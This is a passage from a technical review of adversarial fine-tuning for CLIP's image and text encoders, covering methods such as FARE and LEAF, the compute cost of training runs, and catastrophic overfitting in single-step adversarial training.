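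In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch on both clean and attacked images, with two class tokens of 768 numbers each. The network labelled 83.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly with one token and scored 49.9% under attack at 4/255 with the other. Swapping the token was enough to switch robustness on and off, but it only selects between behaviours the rest of the network has already learned.

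### LEAF: a robust text encoder

All of these methods defend against changes to the image. In image search or image generation, the attacker may instead be the person typing the text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, therefore train all the weights of CLIP's text encoder and leave the vision encoder alone. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), applies FARE's idea to text:

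$$\min_{\psi} \sum_i \; \max_{S' \in \mathcal{C}(S_i), \; d_{\text{Lev}}(S_i, S') \leq k} \|\psi(S') - \psi_{\text{org}}(S_i)\|_2^2$$

The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into another. LEAF trains with k = 1. The set $\mathcal{C}(S_i)$ excludes changes that create a new English word, such as turning "cat" into "car". Without this rule, the encoder would learn to treat the two words alike. When the rule was removed in a test, clean ImageNet accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for the FARE model before its text encoder was trained.

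PGD can't make small steps between letters, so LEAF searches for a harmful change in two rounds:

1. It tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest.
2. It tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest.

LEAF takes 100 evaluations for a sentence of any length and can run each round on a whole batch at once. Charmer, a stronger attack, tries about 2|S| + 1 positions in a sentence of |S| characters, then every character of the alphabet at the best n positions. For a 60-character sentence, an alphabet of 100 characters and n = 20, that comes to 2,121 candidates. Attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds with LEAF and 118 seconds with Charmer. After one epoch of training, robust accuracy on text was 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with Charmer.

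The full training uses 80,000 web captions for 30 epochs. Because FARE and LEAF both keep their encoder close to the original CLIP, they can train separately and still work together. The table shows a ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack, and on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, attacked by changing one character with Charmer:

| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | AG-News, clean | AG-News, robust |
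| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Vision (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Adding LEAF to FARE raises robustness to text changes by 18.7 points, but lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the image and the text only separately, and changing both together might do more damage.

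The two robust encoders also improve image search on COCO when the queries are attacked. After Charmer changed two characters in each query, the top result was correct for 40.2% of queries, compared with 30.7% for the original CLIP. On unchanged queries, the robust encoders scored 48.7% and the original CLIP 49.1%. The LEAF encoder can replace the original text encoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL without retraining the rest. When characters in the captions are attacked, the generated images then match the original captions better.

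## What a fine-tuning run costs

Generating the attacks takes most of the computation in adversarial fine-tuning, so a run's total computation depends on the number of attack steps as well as the number of images and epochs. Simple arithmetic with these three numbers gives a good estimate.

### Counting image passes

If an image pass is one trip forward through the encoder and back, each attack step and each weight update takes one. A run with N training images, E epochs and k attack steps per update therefore takes

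$$N \times E \times (k + 1)$$

passes. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for two epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images with ten attack steps, which makes 1.28 million × 2 × 11 = 28.2 million passes. CLIP's pretraining took 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes. The ratio is 0.22%, in line with their figure of about 0.2%. Two epochs without any attacks would have taken only 0.02%.

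The original TeCoA recipe has ten epochs but only two attack steps. That makes 1.28 million × 10 × 3 = 38.4 million passes, or 0.30% of pretraining.

OpenAI trained its largest vision transformer for 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs, or about 73,700 GPU-hours. At the percentage above, FARE would take about 160 GPU-hours, or 20 hours on a machine with eight V100s. Adversarial pretraining would take thousands of times as long as FARE.

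The passes are not all equally expensive. By the previous section's count, a forward pass alone takes one unit of time, an attack step two and a weight update three. FARE also runs each clean image through the frozen encoder, which adds one unit, because no gradient has to come back. The totals per training image are:

| Recipe | Units per epoch | Epochs | Total units | Share of CLIP's pretraining |
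| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FARE | 10 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 24 | 2 | 48 | 0.16% |
| TeCoA, original | 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 | 10 | 70 | 0.23% |

By this count, pretraining takes three units per image per epoch. It also had to run and update the text encoder for every caption. The table leaves out that compute, which would make both shares slightly smaller. The figure of 0.2% therefore holds under either count.

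These shares compare each run with the pretraining of the same model, so they don't show the effect of model size. The compute for one pass is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. A ViT-B/32 has about 86 million weights in its vision encoder and processes an image as 50 tokens, while a ViT-L/14 has about 304 million weights and processes 257 tokens. One pass through the larger model therefore takes about 18 times as much compute. FARE on a ViT-L/14 needs fewer passes than the original TeCoA on a ViT-B/32, but more than ten times the compute.

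### Recipes and running times

The table lists the main recipes. QT-AFT, the captioning method, is there because its running time is known.

| Recipe | Encoder | Training data | Attack steps | Epochs | Radius | Batch size | Hardware | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA, original | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2 | 10 | 1/255 | – | – | – |
| FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 10 | 2 | 2/255 or 4/255 | 128 | – | – |
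| PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 2 | 10 | 1/255 | – | two RTX 3090s | 2.4 hours |
| QT-AFT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with captions | 10 | 2 | 4/255 | 128 | one A100 | 10 hours |
| AdvFLYP | ViT-B/32 | 1 million web pairs | 2 | at least 11 | 1/255 | 256 | one A100 | – |

AdvFLYP stops only after ten epochs without improvement, so even a run that peaks after the first epoch lasts eleven. A run therefore takes at least 33 million passes, more than FARE, even though AdvFLYP uses two attack steps and FARE uses ten.

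PMG-AFT needs little compute mainly because TinyImageNet has only 100,000 images. Its attacks and updates take 3 million passes over ten epochs. The number of attack steps in the table is uncertain because Wang and colleagues describe a set-up with PGD-2 for training and PGD-10 for testing, but report PGD-10 for both in their results section.

Their running times settle the matter fairly well. Ordinary fine-tuning takes three units per image. PMG-AFT adds four units to TeCoA's cost, three for the clean image's trip through the trainable encoder and one for the attacked image's trip through the frozen one. If 234 seconds, the measured time for an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, corresponds to three units, the other times should be as follows:

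| Training | Predicted, 2 attack steps | Predicted, 10 attack steps | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 234 s | 234 s | 234 s |
| TeCoA | 546 s | 1,794 s | 551 s |
| PMG-AFT | 858 s | 2,106 s | 849 s |

The count's prediction is almost exact for two steps but less accurate for visual prompts. Freezing the encoder's weights saves one unit in seven, so the count predicts 468 seconds per epoch for TeCoA with visual prompts, but the run took 364. Perhaps the two GPUs also saved time by not exchanging gradients for the whole encoder. Either way, freezing weights saves a larger share of the time in a two-step recipe than in a ten-step one.

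We can also use these times to estimate how long the original TeCoA run would take. ImageNet has 12.8 times as many images as TinyImageNet, and Wang and colleagues enlarge the TinyImageNet images to the same 224 × 224 pixels. Ten epochs of TeCoA on ImageNet would then take their two GPUs about 20 hours, if loading the larger files did not slow them down.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that QT-AFT took ten hours on an A100, which provides a check on the estimate of 160 V100-hours for FARE. Both methods use the same number of images, epochs and attack steps, but FARE trains a ViT-L/14, which needs about 4.6 times as much compute per pass as QT-AFT's ViT-B/16. Scaling QT-AFT's time by this factor gives 46 A100-hours for FARE. On paper, an A100 is about 2.5 times as fast as a V100, so the original estimate converts to 64 A100-hours. Training a robust ViT-L/14 therefore takes roughly two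 to three days on a single A100.

### Tuning, captions and testing

The count covers one run and excludes the search for its settings. Schlarmann and colleagues chose their settings on a ViT-B/32 because training the larger ViT-L/14 repeatedly would have taken too much compute. The four search runs together took less than a quarter of the compute of one ViT-L/14 run, but the researchers had to assume that the best settings for the small encoder would also suit the large one.

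Settings don't always carry over between datasets either. *AGFT* compares its method with PMG-AFT on ImageNet. According to its supplement, PMG-AFT's default settings may be poor there because they come from a smaller dataset, so *AGFT* retunes the learning rate. Each value tried requires another training run.

Preparing the data can take far more compute than the training. Captioning ImageNet for QT-AFT took 48 times as many GPU-hours as the fine-tuning. Later runs can reuse the captions, so the captioning is easier to justify for a group that trains many encoders.

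Testing also takes a lot of compute. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of 14 datasets with two 100-step attacks, except on PatchCamelyon, where they could use only one. If every attack runs to the end, testing takes 2.7 million passes per radius, about a tenth as many as the training run. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* also limits AutoAttack to 1,000 images per dataset because of the compute it requires.

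Testing an encoder inside an assistant takes even more compute. To check whether an attacker could make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 150 images per encoder and radius, with 10,000 steps each. Each of these 1.5 million passes also goes through a language model with 7 billion weights. If compute is estimated as weights times tokens, each pass takes more than 20 times as much compute as a pass through the encoder alone. Running this test on one encoder at one radius probably took more compute than training the encoder.

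### Two attack steps or ten

The ten attack steps account for 20 of the 24 units in a FARE epoch. If two steps were enough, an epoch would take eight units, so the whole run would use a third of the compute.

Two or three attack steps are known to be sufficient when training robust ImageNet classifiers for 300 epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten because they thought a run of only two epochs might need more steps to make up for its shortness. Their search for settings could not test this conjecture, because every FARE model in it used ten steps.

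The closest comparison is between the original TeCoA encoder and the retrained one, both ViT-B/32 models trained at 1/255. (The caption of the comparison gives one epoch for the retrained encoder, but the table itself and the text give two.) The results at all three radii are:

| Test | 2 steps, 10 epochs | 10 steps, 2 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, clean | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet, attacked at 1/255 | 35.8% | 53.2% |
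| ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 | 20.1% | 34.5% |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| 13 other datasets, clean | 50.3% | 53.1% |
| 13 other datasets, attacked at 1/255 | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 13 other datasets, attacked at 2/255 | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| 13 other datasets, attacked at 4/255 | 9.8% | 9.6% |

Schlarmann and colleagues say the two runs used the same number of forward and backward passes. This is true of the attacks, which took 20 steps per image in both runs. With weight updates included, the original took 30 passes per image, while the retrained version took 22 and did better on ImageNet.

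The two recipes also differ in optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs, so the improvement can't be credited to the ten steps. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that the original used the optimiser SGD and the retrained version used AdamW. Transformers usually learn faster with Adam-type optimisers. The retrained version's learning rate rose to 0.00001 over the first 7% of training, then fell along a cosine curve.

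The clean accuracy on ImageNet suggests that these other differences matter a great deal. Weaker attacks in training normally leave clean accuracy higher, so the two-step model should have had the advantage. Instead, after ten epochs of training on ImageNet's own labels, it scored 54.6%, below the 62.2% of CLIP without fine-tuning.

A later result supports this. Xing and colleagues trained PMG-AFT on ImageNet with two attack steps, and it labelled 61.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 59.8% for the original CLIP in their test. This isn't a direct test of TeCoA, because PMG-AFT has extra loss terms that protect clean accuracy, but it shows that two-step training need not reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet.

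More steps may still have helped with robustness. On ImageNet, robust accuracy at 1/255 was 76% of clean accuracy for the retrained model and 66% for the original. But on the other datasets, it was 72% for the retrained model and 76% for the original. These results give little reason to prefer ten steps for zero-shot robustness.

The comparison may not apply at larger radii, because two attack steps could be enough at 1/255 and too few at the radii that FARE uses. With a step size of 1/255, an attack at radius 1/255 can move a pixel value across the whole allowed range in two steps. At radius 4/255, crossing the range takes eight steps, and two steps from the clean image get only halfway to the edge. Larger steps would cover the distance but follow the loss less accurately.

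A proper test would change only the number of attack steps, preferably at 4/255, and keep the optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs fixed. Going from two steps to one would reduce a FARE epoch only from eight units to six, and would risk catastrophic overfitting.

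## Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting in pretrained transformers

FGSM takes the least compute of any attack to train with, but it risks catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, often within a single epoch, the model's accuracy under PGD falls to around zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Most research on this collapse concerns convolutional networks trained from random weights. The few experiments on pretrained transformers have conflicting results about how likely it is, and differences in their starting weights may explain much of the conflict.

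### How one step misses the worst point

FGSM's single step finds the worst point along its line only if the loss keeps rising all the way.

Here is an invented example with ε = 8/255. Let t be the distance travelled in the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255. On a straight loss surface the loss might be 0.5 + 0.1t, and on a bent one 0.5 + 0.8t − 0.1t²:

| Distance t | Loss, straight surface | Loss, bent surface |
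| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean image) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 8 (FGSM) | 1.3 | 0.5 |

FGSM reaches the point of highest loss on the straight surface, but on the bent surface it steps past the peak to a point where the loss is the same as on the clean image. The model gives the correct class a probability of 61% there, compared with 12% at the peak. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak in two steps and stays there because it recomputes the gradient after each step.

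FGSM training updates the weights using only the image at t = 8. The bent surface has a lower loss there, 0.5 instead of 1.3, although its maximum loss is much higher. Gradient descent can therefore lower the training loss by bending the surface, since the peak in the middle adds nothing to that loss. PGD training would include images near the peak and so lower it.

The same argument works for any surface that a quadratic describes well. Let g be the gradient at the clean image, p its signs, and H the matrix of second derivatives. A step of size α then changes the loss by about

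$$\alpha \|g\|_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^\top H p$$

If the second term is negative, the loss peaks at $\alpha^* = \|g\|_1 / |p^\top H p|$ and returns to its starting value at $2\alpha^*$. In the example, the slope is 0.8 and the second derivative is −0.2, so the peak is at 4. The FGSM step fails to raise the loss only if ε is at least $2\alpha^*$. For that to happen at ε = 2/255, the loss surface would have to curve four times as sharply, relative to its slope, as at 8/255.

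Teymourian and colleagues found this kind of bending in a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255. When they attacked it with single steps of different sizes, its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller size of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted the step size used in training.

### The comparison with a backdoor

A collapsed network can even classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network, with plain FGSM on PathMNIST, a nine-class set of small colorectal tissue images. The network reached 36.5% accuracy on clean images, 80.8% under FGSM and 1.9% under PGD-10.

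This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation can therefore contain information about the label, and a network can learn to classify by the perturbation instead of by the picture.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea by comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, and the model learns to give a chosen answer when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. In catastrophic overfitting, the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger, although nobody planted it, and the answer it leads to is the correct class. Zhao and colleagues propose that the collapsed network has two pathways, one that responds to the image's content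 and another to the perturbation.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with random starts and a perturbation budget of 16/255 had 26.0% accuracy under PGD-10 at its best epoch. By the end of training, this had fallen to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM had risen from 34.3% to 76.6% and its clean accuracy from 54.7% to 80.8%.

Zhao and colleagues then added a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the running average of perturbations for its class. With this term, the model ended training with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10. This supports the comparison, since the collapse disappeared when the perturbations for a class could no longer converge to a common pattern. A simpler explanation is also possible, that any change that made the perturbations more varied would have helped.

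The comparison also suggests repairs from research on backdoors. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return when FGSM training resumed. Penalising weights far from their layer's average had a more lasting effect. The comparison also fits the geometric account, because a network that recognised the full-size perturbation but no smaller ones would have a bent loss surface.

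### Detection and remedies

The original demonstration comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They tested it with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starts:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from the clean image, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
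| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Clean accuracy can't be used to detect catastrophic overfitting, because it is almost the same when robust accuracy is 0.0% as when it is 44.0%. Accuracy on the training attack is also misleading, because it rises during the collapse. Wong and colleagues instead periodically run PGD on a small batch of training images. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops to zero, the model has collapsed.

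Early stopping ends the run at that point and keeps the weights from before the drop. This preserves some robustness, but clean accuracy in the table is 14 points lower because the training is unfinished.

Random starts add noise within the radius before the gradient step. Without them, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε up or down, so training never includes the values in between. A step of 16/255 brings the problem back because it pushes every pixel value to the edge of the allowed range, wherever it started. A later variant, N-FGSM, uses noise of up to 2ε and doesn't clip the perturbation to the radius.

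Gradient alignment, or GradAlign, adds a penalty when the slope changes direction within the radius:

$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x), \; \nabla_x L(x + \eta)\right)$$

where η is random noise. This keeps the surface straight enough for one step to work, but the additional gradients make training slower.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the step when the loss surface curves. It compares the slopes at the start and end of the step. In the example above, the slope is 0.8 at the clean image and −0.8 at t = 8, and fitting a quadratic to these two values puts the peak at t = 4. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the comparison adds almost no computation. SORA applies the result to the next batch, assuming the weights have hardly changed.

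A similar comparison can be used to predict a collapse. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the agreement between the two gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

None of these remedies works everywhere. On PathMNIST at 8/255, the PreActResNet-18 had these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
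| GradAlign | 45.7% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 83.5% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 77.6% | 50.7% |

Teymourian and colleagues mostly kept the settings that the methods' inventors recommend for CIFAR, and when they searched for better ones, they found none that worked well on both kinds of data. SORA avoided the collapse, but its models were less robust than those trained with two PGD steps. Teymourian and colleagues suggest multi-step training when compute is not a major concern.

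### Fine-tuning from robust weights

Zhao and Bagchi (2025) report the most encouraging results for fine-tuning in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* They fine-tuned the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B/16 on Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both models had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, so their starting weights were robust, unlike CLIP's.

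For each model and dataset, Zhao and Bagchi compared plain FGSM, without random starts, with PGD-7. They updated either all the weights, only a new linear head, the head and the bias terms, or the head and small adapter layers. Training lasted 20 or 40 epochs in nearly all cases. The next table gives the Swin-B's accuracy on Caltech256 under PGD-10, trained and tested at the same radius:

| Radius | All weights, PGD-7 | All weights, FGSM | Linear head, PGD-7 | Linear head, FGSM |
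| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 72.2% | 72.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 4/255 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| 8/255 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| 12/255 | 40.9% | 37.7% | – | – |
| 16/255 | 34.5% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| 24/255 | 2.9% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 10.9% | 5.0% |

FGSM did almost as well as PGD-7 up to 8/255, but full fine-tuning began to collapse at 12/255. The table partly hides this collapse because it reports each run's best epoch, which amounts to early stopping on the test images. Zhao and Bagchi saw no collapse in any run at 4/255 or 8/255, so the choice of epoch matters less there.

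Runs that trained fewer weights stayed stable at larger radii. Training was stable up to 12/255 for the adapters, 16/255 for the bias terms and 32/255 for the linear head. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that this is because these methods restrict how far the model's features can change. When only the head is trained, the encoder's response to each perturbation is fixed, so training can do little to make the loss surface more curved. At 32/255, the head trained with FGSM was stable but not very robust, scoring 79.3% on clean images and 5.0% under attack. Training with PGD-7 raised accuracy under attack to 10.9%, probably because a single step of that size is a weak attack even without catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi also found that FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations agreed less as the radius grew.

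Averaged over the five datasets and the four choices of weights, FGSM lowered the Swin-B's robust accuracy by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, and raised its clean accuracy by 0.35 and 1.21 points. The ViT-B/16, tested only at 8/255, lost 1.85 points of robust accuracy. Under full fine-tuning, which most CLIP methods use, the Swin-B's robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.05 points at 4/255 and 0.95 points at 8/255.

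The robustness held under AutoAttack. On Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers, FGSM and PGD-7 differed on average by at most half a point at either radius.

FGSM took about a quarter of PGD-7's time on average, but the saving depends on which weights are trained. By the count in the previous section, when all weights are updated, FGSM takes five units and PGD-7 takes 17 (29%). When only a linear head is trained, they take three and 15 (20%). The measured ratios on Caltech256 were 29% and 19%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole Swin-B took 2.3 hours, compared with 3.9 for FGSM and 13.5 for PGD-7.

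The usual remedies for catastrophic overfitting did not improve robust accuracy in this setting. On Caltech256 at 8/255, the Swin-B's average robust accuracy was 53.7% with plain FGSM, 53.3% with random starts and 53.7% with gradient alignment, which took 51% longer. FGSM also worked in the two-stage procedure of Hua and colleagues, which trains a head on attacked images before training all the weights. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, training with FGSM in both stages reached 35.3% robust accuracy in 3 hours, compared with 36.6% in 12.5 hours with PGD-7.

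Zhao and Bagchi contrast this with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Caltech256, which collapsed at 8/255. The comparison changes both the architecture and the starting weights, so it can't show which of the two made fine-tuning stable. They chose a ResNet because transformers were too slow to train from scratch. After 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, a transformer had a training accuracy of barely 26%.

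Starting from robust weights should help avoid catastrophic overfitting because a robust model's loss changes little within the perturbation radius, so a single-step attack is fairly accurate at first. FGSM would become inaccurate only after training made the loss surface more sharply curved. An ordinary model's loss surface may be sharply curved from the start.

### Fine-tuning from ordinary weights

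Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023), in *Blacksmith*, had much less success with FGSM. They fine-tuned a ViT-B for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They don't name the starting weights, but Teymourian and colleagues describe the work as using pretraining, and nothing suggests that this pretraining was adversarial. The table gives accuracy under a 30-step PGD attack, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs:

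| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 9.9 ± 14.1% | 16.4 ± 2.2% | 16.4 ± 11.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| FGSM, random starts | 43.2 ± 0.9% | 7.6 ± 10.8% | 8.8 ± 10.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 31.4 ± 22.2% | 21.3 ± 1.2% | 15.6 ± 11.1% | 11.7 ± 1.8% |
| PGD-2 | 43.5 ± 0.1% | 15.9 ± 11.2% | 23.4 ± 0.1% | 11.7 ± 0.1% |
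| Blacksmith, random starts | 44.5 ± 0.3% | 24.2 ± 0.5% | 24.6 ± 0.2% | 12.5 ± 0.2% |

The large standard deviations show that some runs collapsed and others didn't. For plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures are only possible if two of the three runs ended near zero and the other near 30%. N-FGSM's figures at the same radius fit two runs at about 47% and one at zero. If so, N-FGSM was more robust than every other method in the column in the two runs that didn't collapse.

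Salmani and colleagues' results show that remedies developed for convolutional networks are unreliable on vision transformers, a slightly narrower finding than their conclusion that the remedies don't carry over. Random starts avoided catastrophic overfitting in all three runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On the smaller ViT-Small, N-FGSM avoided it on both datasets at both radii and scored 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four points above PGD-2.

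Blacksmith, the paper's own method, randomly applies one of two kinds of update to each batch. The first is ordinary FGSM training of the whole network. The second runs PGD-2 through only the first seven of the 12 transformer layers and uses the resulting images to train the first six. Since this attack passes through about half the network, its two steps take about as much compute as one step through the full network. The second kind makes up two thirds of the updates in the first half of training and one third in the second half.

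The idea is that later layers can do little to repair a perturbation that the early layers have let through. A measurement during N-FGSM training gives some evidence that the later layers also play a role. Their amplification of the perturbation jumped at the eighth epoch, when the network collapsed. No Blacksmith run collapsed, and the method took 3.9 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.0 for FGSM, 5.5 for PGD-2 and 17.7 for PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, the version without random starts scored 40.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

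Zhao and Bagchi also fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with plain FGSM, and got 57.1% accuracy under PGD-10 without collapse. In the same setting, two of Salmani and colleagues' three runs collapsed. The robust starting weights are the most obvious difference, but the learning rates and epoch counts also differed.

The learning-rate schedule alone can determine whether single-step training produces a robust model. Salmani and colleagues trained their single-step baselines with two schedules and reported the better one in their main results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM with random starts reached 43.2% robust accuracy with a schedule that lowers the rate in stages. With the other schedule, which raises the rate and then lowers it, all three runs ended at 0.0%.

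### Transformers trained from scratch

Teymourian and colleagues find some evidence that small transformers are less prone to collapse. They trained a ViT-Small with plain FGSM at 8/255, apparently from random weights. It reached 25.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both FGSM and PGD-10 attacks, with no sign of collapse. The two gradients that SORA compares had a cosine similarity close to 1 in the transformer, but this could fall to about 0.7 in ResNets.

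However, this network had learned very little, with a clean accuracy of 38.0% compared with 73.0% when trained on clean images. A model that hardly fits its training data may not yet have begun to overfit to the attack. On PathMNIST, which the ViT-Small learned more easily, FGSM training did collapse, with 82.4% accuracy under FGSM and 8.2% under PGD-10. Teymourian and colleagues say the question needs further study.

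Rebuffi and colleagues tried single-step training on a larger transformer, a ViT-B/16 with separate class tokens for clean and attacked images. They used a radius of 4/255, which is within the range used for CLIP. Replacing PGD-2 with either FGSM with random starts or N-FGSM reduced robust accuracy under PGD-40 to 0.0%. They suspect catastrophic overfitting but did not test for it directly. The separate tokens may have encouraged it by marking which images contain a perturbation.

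Wong and colleagues did not have this problem with a convolutional ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After 15 epochs, FGSM training with random starts reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. "Free" adversarial training reached 43.3% and 31.1% but took more than four times as many hours. Single-step training can therefore be stable at a small radius, but it isn't always.

### Single-step training for CLIP

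The CLIP recipes in the previous section use two or ten attack steps, so their results don't show how CLIP would respond to fine-tuning with a single-step attack. Experiments on other models have had mixed results.

The small perturbation radii used for CLIP are the best reason to hope that single-step training can avoid catastrophic overfitting. Most CLIP encoders are trained at 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255, where the loss surface must curve more sharply for FGSM to miss its maximum. The runs are also short, which leaves less time for a collapse to develop. FARE takes two epochs, compared with 20 to 40 in the experiments on pretrained transformers.

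Low learning rates should help too, because each update can then bend the surface only slightly. FARE's rate peaks at 0.00001, while Zhao and Bagchi used 0.05 by default, but the two aren't directly comparable because FARE uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's update, and they used plain SGD. The effect of the schedule in Salmani and colleagues' runs is better evidence that the learning rate matters, although it doesn't show what rate would be safe for CLIP.

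The main reason for caution is that CLIP starts with no robustness, so the stability that Zhao and Bagchi found may not apply, at least early in the run. CLIP's encoders are also at least as large as the ViT-B models that collapsed, which limits what one can infer about CLIP from the ViT-Small.

FARE already needs a random start because its loss is bowl-shaped near the clean image at the start of fine-tuning. The gradient at a random point depends heavily on where the noise landed, so a single step would be a weak attack even without catastrophic overfitting. TeCoA doesn't have this problem, since its cross-entropy loss already has a useful gradient at the clean image.

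Training could get closer to Zhao and Bagchi's conditions by starting with PGD and switching to FGSM once the encoder is fairly robust, or by using FGSM only to adapt an existing TeCoA or FARE encoder to a new dataset. Both ideas follow from Zhao and Bagchi's results on other models and would need testing on CLIP.

Switching to a single-step attack would cut the compute for a ten-step FARE epoch to a quarter, but would cut a two-step TeCoA epoch only from seven units of compute to five. Training with PGD-2 is also much less prone to collapse than single-step training. In Salmani and colleagues' main results, it failed only on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, four times the largest radius commonly used for CLIP.

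Anyone who tries FGSM on CLIP can check for a collapse with little extra compute. Running PGD-10 on one batch and then classifying the attacked images takes 21 units per image, about as much as four TeCoA updates with FGSM. A check after every 100 updates would therefore add about 4% to the training time. If the weights are also saved at each check, a run that collapses loses at most the last 100 updates and can continue from the saved weights with two attack steps instead of one.

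## Accuracy and robustness on datasets the fine-tuning never saw

Adversarial fine-tuning usually trains on ImageNet alone, but people use CLIP on many other kinds of images. To test how well the robustness transfers, Schlarmann and colleagues evaluated four fine-tuned ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet and 13 zero-shot datasets. They attacked each image with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack.

### The trade set by the training radius

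The table gives averages over the 13 zero-shot datasets:

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE-2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |

(CLIP's 73.1% appears to include ImageNet. The 13 other datasets alone average 72.9%.)

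Training at the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by about six points for both methods, but it improves FARE's robustness more than TeCoA's. FARE-4 is 2.8 points more robust than FARE-2 at 2/255 and 11.9 points more robust at 4/255. TeCoA-4 is 4.9 points more robust than TeCoA-2 at 4/255 but 1.3 points less robust at 2/255.

A larger training radius can lower robust accuracy by lowering clean accuracy, which robust accuracy cannot exceed. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so any image the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. At an attack radius of 2/255, TeCoA-4 keeps 78% of its clean accuracy and TeCoA-2 keeps 73%, but TeCoA-4 has lower clean accuracy to begin with.

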